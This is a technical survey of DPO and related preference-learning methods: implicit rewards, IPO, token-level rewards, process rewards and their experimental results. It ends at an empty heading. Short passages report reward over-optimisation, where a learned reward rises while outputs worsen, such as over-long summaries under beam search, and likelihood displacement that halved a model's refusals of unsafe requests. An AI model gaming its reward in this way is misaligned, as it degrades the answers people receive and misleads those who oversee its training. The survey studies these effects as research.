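The ranking is the same in each row because f is convex, which makes its derivative increase with u. The gaps differ in size, so an observer who assumes the wrong penalty will rank the answers correctly but misjudge how much better one is than another.

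The chi-squared row is valid only because all three answers have positive probability. The penalty's derivative stays finite at u = 0, so it can allow an answer's probability to fall to zero, which is why Wang and colleagues' theorem excludes it. However, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes chi-squared penalties as a more aggressive restraint that reduces over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that an algorithm with this penalty is provably robust to over-optimisation, unlike standard DPO. Adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty restores the inversion, because the derivative then contains log u.

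### Preferences close to certainty

The Bradley–Terry model turns a preference probability p into a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% widens the gap by 2.3, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. If one answer always wins, the gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then never gives the losing answer, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect in holding the policy near the reference.

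Preference data often looks unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, giving an observed preference of 100%. The dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used has only one label for each pair of answers, so every observed preference is 0 or 1. Fitting these preferences exactly would require infinite log-ratios. In practice, training stops long before that, so the size of an implicit reward may depend partly on when training stopped.

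RLHF has the same optimum as DPO in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is less prone to overfitting in practice. Trainers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite, so the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference policy. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats one drawn from a fixed distribution μ, minus the usual KL penalty. Its optimal policy satisfies

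β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = p(y beats an answer from μ) + a constant for the prompt.

IPO trains with a squared loss that pulls the difference between the two answers' log-ratios towards 1/(2β). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that this keeps the policy's log-ratios close to the reference's, a property that the minimiser of the DPO loss lacks.

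When one of two answers always wins and both the reference and μ are uniform, DPO gives the winner probability 1 at every β, while IPO gives it 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small policies on three answers, using one comparison per pair and a consistent ranking. DPO converged to the top answer at every temperature they tried. At β = 1, the minimum of the IPO loss gives the three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

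IPO also changes what the log-ratio measures. In a DPO model it estimates a Bradley–Terry score, but in an IPO model it estimates a probability of winning, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the competing answers. An answer that beats weak answers and loses to strong ones has a high reward if μ consists mostly of weak answers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore treats μ as part of the problem to solve. An observer who has only the two models' probabilities can't tell which loss produced them.

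People's preferences may also not fit any reward. If annotators prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, no scores can reproduce their choices. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF still have the same optimal policy in such cases, as long as a best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward exists. If the cycle is symmetric, that reward is the same for all three answers, and so is the log-ratio, so the cycle can't be recovered from it.

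### Answers missing from the data

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratios between the probabilities of answers that annotators compared. If the data in the three-answer example compare the first and second answers but never include the third, the loss is the same for all the policies below.

| | First | Second | Third | Implicit reward of third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.62 | 0.372 | 0.008 | −2.53 |
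| Policy 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Policy 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.79 |

In each case, the first answer's implicit reward is 0.18 below the second's, as the data require. The third answer's reward can be anything below log 10 = 2.30, the value at which that answer would have all the probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that IPO's loss also has infinitely many minimisers when the data omit an answer, so bounding the reward gaps doesn't solve this problem. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution requires the data to cover every answer the reference can give.

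Policy 3 makes both compared answers less likely than they were under the reference. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) discusses several studies of this effect in language models, where DPO training can reduce the preferred answer's probability as long as the rejected answer's falls further. The lost probability has to go to other answers, including some that nobody has judged.

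If an answer appears in only one comparison and loses, DPO pushes its probability towards zero based on that single result. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be common when there are many possible answers and little data.

For nearly every prompt, almost all possible answers are missing from the data. The implicit rewards of the missing answers depend on how the network generalises from the answers it was trained on.

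### When the network can't represent the optimum

The derivation of DPO assumes that training can set the probability of every answer separately. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and answers, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the implicit reward, among those the network can express, whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair of answers is compared in the data. If the network can express the true reward, up to a function of the prompt, these frequencies don't matter. Otherwise, they can determine which answer the model comes to favour.

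Their example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference, and a policy with one parameter, θ. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. Their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets βθ = 1. This lowers the probability of the second answer, the best one, and ranks it last. The table shows the results for different datasets at β = 10, with unlimited comparisons.

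| Comparisons in the data | θ | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Almost all first against third | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Almost all first against second | −0.05 | 1.02 |
| Almost all second against third | −0.20 | 1.07 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.04 | 1.01 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 1.02 |

In the second row, DPO produces a worse policy than the reference policy it started from, even though the annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and the optimisation was exact. RLHF with an accurate reward can't do this, because keeping the reference policy is always an option. The policy with the highest reward isn't the best by the RLHF objective, because it departs too far from the reference.

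An example with one parameter proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens in large models. The mismatch behind it is plausible, though. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO both recover the optimal policy if their networks can represent the true reward and that policy. It also considers a network that can represent the reward but not the policy, since the optimal policy may be more complicated than the reward it maximises.

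With a restricted network, more reward functions also fit the same policy. In the example, when β is large, the RLHF policy depends only on the difference between the first two rewards, because changing θ mainly moves probability between those two answers. The third answer's reward could be almost anything, but the log-ratio still assigns it a value. At the RLHF optimum, the implicit rewards are about −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the third answer ranks second, although its true reward is the lowest.

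Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for large β, the log-ratio is approximately the reward with the smallest average square under the reference policy, among the rewards that fit. IQ-Learn's penalty also favoured rewards with a small average square, and here too the choice is unrelated to what the annotators want. The log-ratio was correct up to a function of the prompt when the policy was unrestricted, but with a restricted policy it can misrank even the answers to a single prompt.

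Their repair, AuxDPO, adds an extra number δ to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty steers these numbers towards combinations that leave the RLHF policy unchanged. In the example, δ can be 1.5 for the first two answers and 0 for the third. Adding these values to the implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so fitting the comparisons no longer requires a θ that distorts the policy. For large β, the method recovers the RLHF policy whichever pairs are most common in the data.

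Gopalan and colleagues also trained three language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and compared how often each method led a model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one. After training on general preference data, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 39% of the exam questions in MMLU-Pro with AuxDPO and 27% with DPO, up from 25% before training. These tests measure the model's own choices, so they don't establish whether its log-ratio is closer to the annotators' reward. By design, AuxDPO puts part of that reward in δ, which an observer with only the trained model and its reference doesn't have.

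## From whole answers to single tokens (2024)

DPO treats a complete answer as one action, but a language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived DPO at the token level. Their derivation gives each token a number, β log(π/π_ref), that looks like a reward for writing that token, but many other token rewards fit the model equally well.

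### Text generation as a decision process

In the token-level decision process, the state s is the text so far: the prompt and whatever the model has written after it. The action a is the next token, and the next state s' is the same text with that token added, so nothing is left to chance once the model has picked a token. An answer finishes with a special end token, after which there are no more rewards, and γ is 1. The log-ratio identity becomes

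**β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s),**

where V is zero for a finished answer.

In standard RLHF, the reward model scores only finished answers, so apart from the KL penalty, PPO receives zero reward on every token but the last. Rafailov and colleagues let every token have its own reward. They assume annotators compare two answers by their total rewards, following the Bradley–Terry model.

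IQ-Learn's proof that each action-value function Q corresponds to exactly one reward requires a discount factor γ below 1. Rafailov and colleagues instead rely on the fact that a text only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state. The Q-value of a token that ends the answer is its reward. The other Q-values can be computed by working backwards from the ends of the longest answers. At each point in a text, the log-sum-exp of the Q-values gives V, and adding V to the previous token's reward gives that token's Q-value. Each reward therefore determines one Q. Conversely, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') gives one reward for each Q.

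To get back to DPO, add up the identity over all the tokens of an answer y to a prompt x. Each V in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only V(x) survives. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer:

**total reward of y = V(x) + β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).**

V(x) cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, as β log Z(x) did before, so the DPO loss is unchanged. Anyone with a DPO model and its reference model can therefore compute the token log-ratios without further training.

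### Every language model is optimal for something

Rafailov and colleagues conclude from the one-to-one map that a language model is always the optimal Q function for some token reward. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. They read the logits as Q-values. Their Q includes the term β log π_ref. If Q is instead defined as in the soft Bellman equation, β times the logit corresponds to Q(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s).

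The claim is true, but by Cao and colleagues' theorem it holds for a network with random weights as well as a trained one. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved. Adding the same number to all the logits at one point in a text is again potential shaping, with one free number for each possible preceding text.

### Three experiments with Reddit summaries

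Rafailov and colleagues tested their interpretation of DPO mainly on the open model Pythia 2.8B, which they trained to summarise Reddit posts.

Rafailov and colleagues first looked at whether the token log-ratios identify mistakes. In one post, the writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars, received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by its log-ratio. The wrong salary and job level stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. In two further examples, the tokens that stood out were an invented "busted knee" and a misplaced "iPhone". The training data contained only judgements of whole summaries, so the model must have inferred which kinds of detail matter. A few examples can't show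 how often this works, and the researchers call for a larger study.

The second experiment used beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. A search guided by rewards would choose the next few tokens to maximise the sum of their rewards, β log π_ref for each token, and the value V of the text they lead to. By the log-ratio identity, this sum equals V(s), the value of the current text s, plus β times the log-probability of the tokens under the optimal policy. Since V(s) is the same for every candidate, the most probable tokens also maximise the sum, and no separate reward or value model is needed to find them.

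Keeping five candidates instead of one raised the model's win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 held-out posts. The gain appeared in models trained at three different temperatures. With more than five candidates, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation of a learned reward.

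The equivalence is exact, but the term β log π_ref can change which answer the search chooses. In the earlier example with three answers, beam search would choose the first, which has the lowest reward. Beam search can also improve text from models without preference training, so a higher win rate is weak evidence that the search was following a learned reward.

The third experiment concerned the drop in the preferred answers' probability during DPO training, which Rafailov and colleagues explain with an identity. If we average the implicit reward over answers drawn from the reference model, we get

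E[ β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −β KL(π_ref‖π).

The average is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the two models differ. In the three-answer example it is −0.04. Trainers commonly make the reference model by imitating the preferred answers. If the imitation is good, those answers are much like draws from the reference, so their average implicit reward has to fall. In the experiment, when the reference model was made this way, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during training, while the gap between them widened. Without the imitation step, the average showed little trend, and the implicit rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

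This explains the direction of the change but not its size or where the lost probability goes. It also means that a negative implicit reward doesn't show that an answer is bad. Answers drawn from the trained model have a positive average implicit reward, β KL(π‖π_ref), which is 0.05 in the same example. So each model's own answers get a higher implicit reward, on average, when that model is in the numerator of the ratio, regardless of what the training was for.

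### Moving reward along an answer

Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent any token reward, up to potential shaping. Shaping leaves much of the reward fixed in most environments but very little in text, because each text has only one predecessor.

Take two token rewards, r and r′, and suppose that for every answer to a prompt x, the total under r′ is higher than the total under r by the same constant c(x). For any unfinished or finished text s, let D(s) be the sum of r′ − r over the tokens written so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to s, so D(s) has a single value. Now choose the potential Φ(s) = c(x) − D(s). It is zero for every finished answer, and

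r′(s,a) − r(s,a) = D(s') − D(s) = Φ(s) − Φ(s').

The two rewards differ only by potential shaping, so they have the same optimal policy. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal policy, the formula for the total reward shows that their totals for any answer differ by the difference between their values of V(x), which depends only on the prompt. The policy therefore determines each answer's total up to a constant per prompt, but does not constrain how that total is divided among the tokens.

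The argument would fail for the two-room agent, which can reach the same room by many routes with different total rewards. In text, one can choose any rewards for the tokens before the last, then set the last token's reward to give each answer the right total.

Counting gives the same result. Suppose a prompt has M possible answers and N unfinished texts between the prompt and those answers. Every token leads to a different text, so there are N + M token rewards. The potential has N + 1 free values, one for each unfinished text and one for the prompt. Subtracting these leaves M − 1 free values, which matches the number of independent probabilities for M answers.

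Suppose β = 1 and the two tokens of a short answer have log-ratios of 0.7 and −0.2. The table shows three token rewards that make the same model optimal, provided the rewards for the other answers change in the same way.

| | First token | Second token | Total | V after the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratios as rewards | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everything on the last token | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
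| A penalty on the first token | −5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.7 |

The first token may be good in itself, neutral, or bad in itself but a step towards something better. In the second row, the model gives it a higher probability only because of what can follow.

The two sets of rewards would lead to different behavior if every answer had to stop after one token. If the reference model picks this first token with probability 0.4, the trained model picks it with probability 0.81. Under the new rule, an agent rewarded by the log-ratios would still pick it with probability 0.81, while an agent whose rewards all came with the second token would receive no reward and go back to the reference model's 0.4.

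More comparisons of whole answers can't settle the matter. As with inverse preference learning, comparing passages that end in different places could settle it if people judged each passage by its content and not by where it was leading.

The log-ratio measures the soft advantage, which is the same in all three rows of the table. If the reward comes only at the end, the log-ratio of an earlier token is V(s') − V(s), the amount by which writing the token raises or lowers the soft value of the answer so far. On this reading, the low log-ratio of "250k" in the Reddit summary means that a summary containing it is likely to end up worse. It doesn't show that the annotators disliked that token itself rather than the sentence it is in.

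Researchers can use an outside source to assign credit to particular parts of an answer. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score every sentence on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and multiplied each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by its sentence's score. Qwen2-7B's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 30.3% with this method and 29.4% with ordinary DPO, a difference well within the margin of error of about two points. The multiplication amounts to using a different temperature for each sentence, so someone who later converted the model's log-ratios to rewards with a single β, without the scores, would misjudge the sentences' relative rewards.

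### Tools, users and luck

The values cancel along an answer only because the next state is certain. A model that calls a search engine or talks to a user can't know what text will come back. The identity still holds for each token, but with the average E[V(s')] in place of V(s'), and adding it up now gives

total reward = V(x) + Σ β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + Σ ( V(s') − E[V(s')] ).

The last sum measures luck, the difference between what came back and what the model could expect. Its average is zero, but it differs between two attempts at the same prompt, so it doesn't cancel when annotators compare the attempts.

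This can reverse the preference DPO learns. Suppose β = 1 and a model can either answer directly, for a reward of 1, or search first. The search succeeds one time in five, for a reward of 10, and earns 0 when it fails. Searching has an average reward of 2, so its log-ratio in the optimal policy is 1 higher than that of answering directly. Annotators who see the results prefer the searched answer nearly always when the search succeeds and 27% of the time when it fails, or 42% overall. The decision to search has the same log-ratio whatever the search returns, so DPO fits that log-ratio to the 42% and puts it 0.34 below that of answering directly.

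*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives an even simpler case. The model has only one possible action, and a fair coin then decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. No policy can change the odds, so the prompt's value is 0.5. But if we apply the whole-answer formula and count the coin's result as part of the answer, then at β = 1 the "optimal" policy gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.73, and the prompt's value is 0.62. The formula treats the coin as something the model controls. The soft Bellman equation avoids this mistake because it averages over the coin's outcomes without changing their odds.

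Rafailov and colleagues suggest extending DPO to long conversations and to agents that browse the web. Their derivation covers these cases only if the same action always gets the same reply. When replies are random, the policy no longer determines even the total reward for each attempt, since a search that always received a reward of 2 would lead to the same behaviour as one that received 10 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise.

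### Training with the identity built in

Some newer methods use the token identity to avoid training a separate value network. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, treat programming problems where the reward is 0 if the finished program passes all its tests and −1 if it doesn't. All the reward comes with the last token, so the potential is no longer free, and the value of an unfinished program is a running sum:

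V(s) = V(x) + the sum of β log(π/π_ref) over the tokens written so far.

Before training, the researchers estimate V(x) from 800 of the reference model's attempts at each problem. For any policy, the running sum then satisfies the soft Bellman equation at every token before the last, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Training only has to make the sum at the end of a program equal its reward.

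Cohen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way and compared the results with PPO's. Their method solved more problems within ten attempts, and training ran about 85% faster because the method could learn from older data and transferred model weights less often. PPO did better on the first attempt, solving 8.4% of problems compared with 6.3%. Fitting the running sum to direct estimates of the success rate partway through a program improved the results further, so values that agree with each other can still be inaccurate.

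On new problems, the log-ratios are probably soft advantages for some reward other than passing the tests. At the temperature used, about 0.087, the optimal policy for passing the tests would multiply the reference model's odds of success by 100,000. If the reference solved a problem once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy would solve it 99% of the time. The first-attempt rate of 6.3% is probably far below what that policy would achieve.

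Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, use a similar identity with a different V. Theirs is the reward that the policy can expect to collect, with no deduction for later KL penalties, and the identity gains a term:

β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + γV(s') − V(s) + β KL(s),

where KL(s) is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at s. VIMPO trains the model so that the sum of the log-ratios minus the KL terms matches the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. It also uses each token's log-ratio minus the KL term as the advantage in a PPO-style update.

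Kang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and compared VIMPO with GRPO, a common method that gives every token in an answer the same credit. VIMPO averaged 39.5% over four benchmarks and GRPO 37.4%. When they flipped a quarter of the training rewards at random, VIMPO scored 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO 32.2%. Each result comes from a single training run.

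Leaving out later penalties makes the reward harder to recover because, as Zhang points out, a policy built from such values is not in general the one that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Zhang's own token-level method doesn't produce that policy either. It uses the model that generated the training data as the reference, and moves towards tokens that would have earned more if that older model had finished the answer. Its loss is a squared error, so the randomness in tool outputs averages out and doesn't bias the training. In the search example, the method would give the correct difference of 1.

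A small example shows how far the three notions of value can differ. A model can stop immediately for a reward of 1, or continue and then choose between a token with reward 2 and one with reward 0. The reference policy gives equal probability to both options at each step, and β = 1.

| Value of continuing | Amount | Probability of continuing | Inferred gap between the best answer and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
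| Soft value | 1.43 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Expected reward under the trained model (VIMPO) | 1.76 | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| Expected reward under the older model (Zhang, one update) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The last column shows the gap an observer calculates by summing each answer's log-ratios, as in DPO. The true gap is 1, and only the policy trained on soft values yields that value.

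## How well recovered rewards judge new answers and steps (2024–2026)

A log-ratio is useful for judging new answers and steps only if it can rank ones that nobody has labelled. It may rank them wrongly because the trained policy isn't the optimum that the formula assumes, because the training data don't determine the ranking, or because the network extrapolates badly from the data. Experiments since 2024 help to distinguish these causes.

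### Implicit and explicit reward models

Ordinary RLHF uses an explicit reward model. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and an added linear layer turns that list into a score. An implicit reward model instead uses β log(π/π_ref) as the score. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

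Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new comparisons from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On comparisons from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by up to 7%. They then used each kind of model to label data for two more rounds of DPO. Gemma-2B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

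One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it is also a generator, and writing a correct answer is often harder than checking one. But Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that judging well doesn't require generating well. Suppose we multiply the reference probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward δ higher than every incorrect one, so the implicit reward separates them perfectly. Yet the model's chance of answering correctly grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = β, a model that solved a problem once in a billion attempts would now solve it fewer than three times in a billion.

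They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs and the explicit model in 98.0%, but the implicit model couldn't generate any valid routes. The log-ratio formula can therefore represent an accurate judge, and the weakness Lin and colleagues found must have another cause.

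### Why wording matters

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to how each model's scores change during training. If the hidden representations are fixed, a training step raises an explicit model's score for a new answer when that answer's representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. Representations capture much of an answer's meaning, so what the model learns can carry over to answers with different wording. An implicit model's score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens.

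Suppose a model gives the one-token answers "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. The probabilities become 0.70, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.06. At β = 1, "Sure" and "Never" have the same implicit reward, −0.45, because both lost the same share of their probability to "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and fixed representations, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit model can rank these pairs correctly if the tokens' representations are well organised.

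With longer answers, the result can be worse than a tie. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of alternative tokens, which often mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

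They also trained both kinds from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real datasets. The table gives their average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test comparisons | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
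| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Both kinds of model in each row had the same training data, so the differences come from how the networks generalise. The gap remained when the researchers removed the reference from the implicit reward, so the reference doesn't cause it either. Reliance on wording fits most of the table, but it doesn't explain why implicit models trained on chat were ten points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. Lin and colleagues' finding may therefore apply more to new datasets of chat and summaries than to new subjects.

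### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in preferred answers' probability during DPO training. The drop is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but that probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

They showed this by training models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. Something similar happened in models that hadn't first imitated the preferred answers, so Rafailov and colleagues' explanation, which relies on that imitation, can't fully account for the effect.

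A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying the hidden representation of the text so far by a list of numbers belonging to that token. Preferring "No" to "Never" pushes the representation towards whatever distinguishes "No" from "Never". Suppose one number in each token's list measures how negative the word is, and training lowers the matching part of the representation by 2. At β = 1, the results are:

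| Token | Negativity | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0.10 | 0.004 | −3.28 |
| No | 1 | 0.85 | 0.24 | −1.28 |
| Yes | −1 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 2.72 |

The log-ratio ranks the compared pair correctly, but it ranks "Yes" above both. The formula is working properly, since the new policy is optimal for these rewards. The comparison contained no information about "Yes", and the network generalized poorly to it.

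The same effect can undo safety training. When Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. If the starting model is the reference, some of the harmful answers must now have positive implicit rewards.

A score computed from the network's hidden representations could predict which comparisons would cause displacement. Let H₊ be the sum of these representations along the preferred answer, and H₋ the sum along the rejected one. The score is H₊·H₋ − |H₊|², and a high value means that the network represents the two answers similarly. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss. Filtering the data can therefore fix the problem, but which pairs to remove depends on the network.

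### Scoring steps with labels for whole answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which helps find mistakes and guide training. Labelling the steps takes a lot of work. One common method completes each partial solution several times and counts the successes, so a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 extra completions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost by training a log-ratio on whole solutions marked right or wrong, then reading it off partway through. Let r(y) be the implicit reward of a complete answer y, and let s be a partial one. They prove that

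**β log( π(s|x) / π_ref(s|x) ) = β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) ],**

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might finish s. The left side is Cohen and colleagues' running sum with the prompt's value set to zero, and the right side is the soft value of s when the whole reward r(y) comes at the end.

The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, so the step scores are as accurate as r(y) is on the answers the reference model might go on to write. The researchers had labels for only eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, so the scores' accuracy depends on how well r(y) generalises to unlabelled answers.

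Yuan and colleagues tried several losses, including DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions and cross-entropy on individual solutions, which treats σ(r(y)) as the probability that y is correct. With cross-entropy, the prompt's unknown constant no longer cancels. The average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference's answers is always 1, so if the reference solves a problem half the time, the average implicit reward of its correct solutions is at most β log 2. At their temperature, β = 0.05, this bound is 0.035, which σ converts to a 51% chance of being correct. The rewards can still rank solutions to the same problem, but σ(r(y)) is a poor estimate of the probability that a solution is correct.

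To test the judges, the researchers generated up to 64 solutions to each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark and kept the one whose worst step scored highest. Averaged over three generating models, the chosen solution was correct 50.4% of the time with the DPO version and 48.4% with cross-entropy. Math-Shepherd, which learns from labels made by finishing partial solutions, reached 47.8% when trained on the same problems and needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Further training on step labels didn't help, though the labels were noisy. Leaving out the reference when scoring also made little difference, so the test gives little evidence about whether the exact log-ratio matters.

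However, the DPO version was much worse at solving problems than the reference model it started from, with 25.8% accuracy on MATH-500 compared with 45.2%. If the log-ratio had ranked every correct solution above every incorrect one, training would have raised the probability of a correct solution. The log-ratio must therefore overrate some wrong solutions, including ones the trained model now tends to write. This failure of generalisation didn't show up when the log-ratio was used to choose among other models' solutions.

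### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these step scores to train another model. Their method, PRIME, keeps a policy, an implicit reward model and a fixed reference, all starting from the same network. It repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and an automatic checker marks them.
2. The reward model trains on those marks with cross-entropy.
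3. Each token gets an advantage, which combines the log-ratios from that token onwards with the checker's mark, each measured against the other solutions to the same problem.
4. The policy takes a PPO step using these advantages.

PRIME updates its reward model throughout training, which keeps the reward model from becoming outdated as the policy changes. After 240 steps of PRIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% after the same training with only the checker's marks. PRIME also reached the same training reward in 2.5 times fewer steps.

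This gain doesn't show that the token scores assign credit correctly, because PRIME can benefit from the log-ratios even though, as the last section proved, they don't determine how much reward each token earned. With γ = 1 and before PRIME compares the solution with others, the log-ratios from a token onwards add up to r(y) minus the learned value of the text before that token. Because this value depends only on the earlier text, subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of a policy update, but it can make the updates less noisy.

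### A separate network for token scores

In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a less favorable example than Rafailov and colleagues' example of the wrong salary. In right and wrong solutions to a school mathematics problem, a DPO model's log-ratios were largest on line breaks and did not highlight the dollar amounts that mattered. They attribute this to using one network for both writing and judging.

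The alternative, Q-RM, is a separate network that takes the text and a candidate token as input and outputs a score Z(s,a) for the token. A softmax of these scores defines a policy that is used only for judging. A token's log-probability under this policy is Z(s,a) minus the log-sum-exp of Z over all possible tokens. The log-sum-exp takes too much compute because the network would have to score every token in the vocabulary.

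Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step, so the log-sum-exp is close to the largest Z. They then replace the remaining differences between answers with a constant. The final loss trains the average Z of the preferred answer to exceed that of the rejected one by a margin.

This gives up part of the inversion, because adding the same number to every token's Z in one state changes Q-RM's loss but not the log-probabilities. The loss and the network now set the level of the scores. Assuming near-certainty is also awkward for an inversion, which relies on how often the agent takes its worse actions.

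Q-RM still worked well. With 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same data, PPO brought a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to an average of 52.6% on two mathematics benchmarks using Q-RM, 48.0% using DPO log-ratios and 47.0% using Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy version. On one of these benchmarks, DPO log-ratios distinguished correct from incorrect whole solutions better than Q-RM did, yet produced a worse policy. The ability to rank whole answers is therefore a poor guide to the quality of token scores. Q-RM's results support a different way of generalising from the same data, rather than the log-ratio formula. Q-RM perhaps generalises differently because its network reads each token before scoring it, as an explicit reward model does.

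### Training on the sum and scoring the parts

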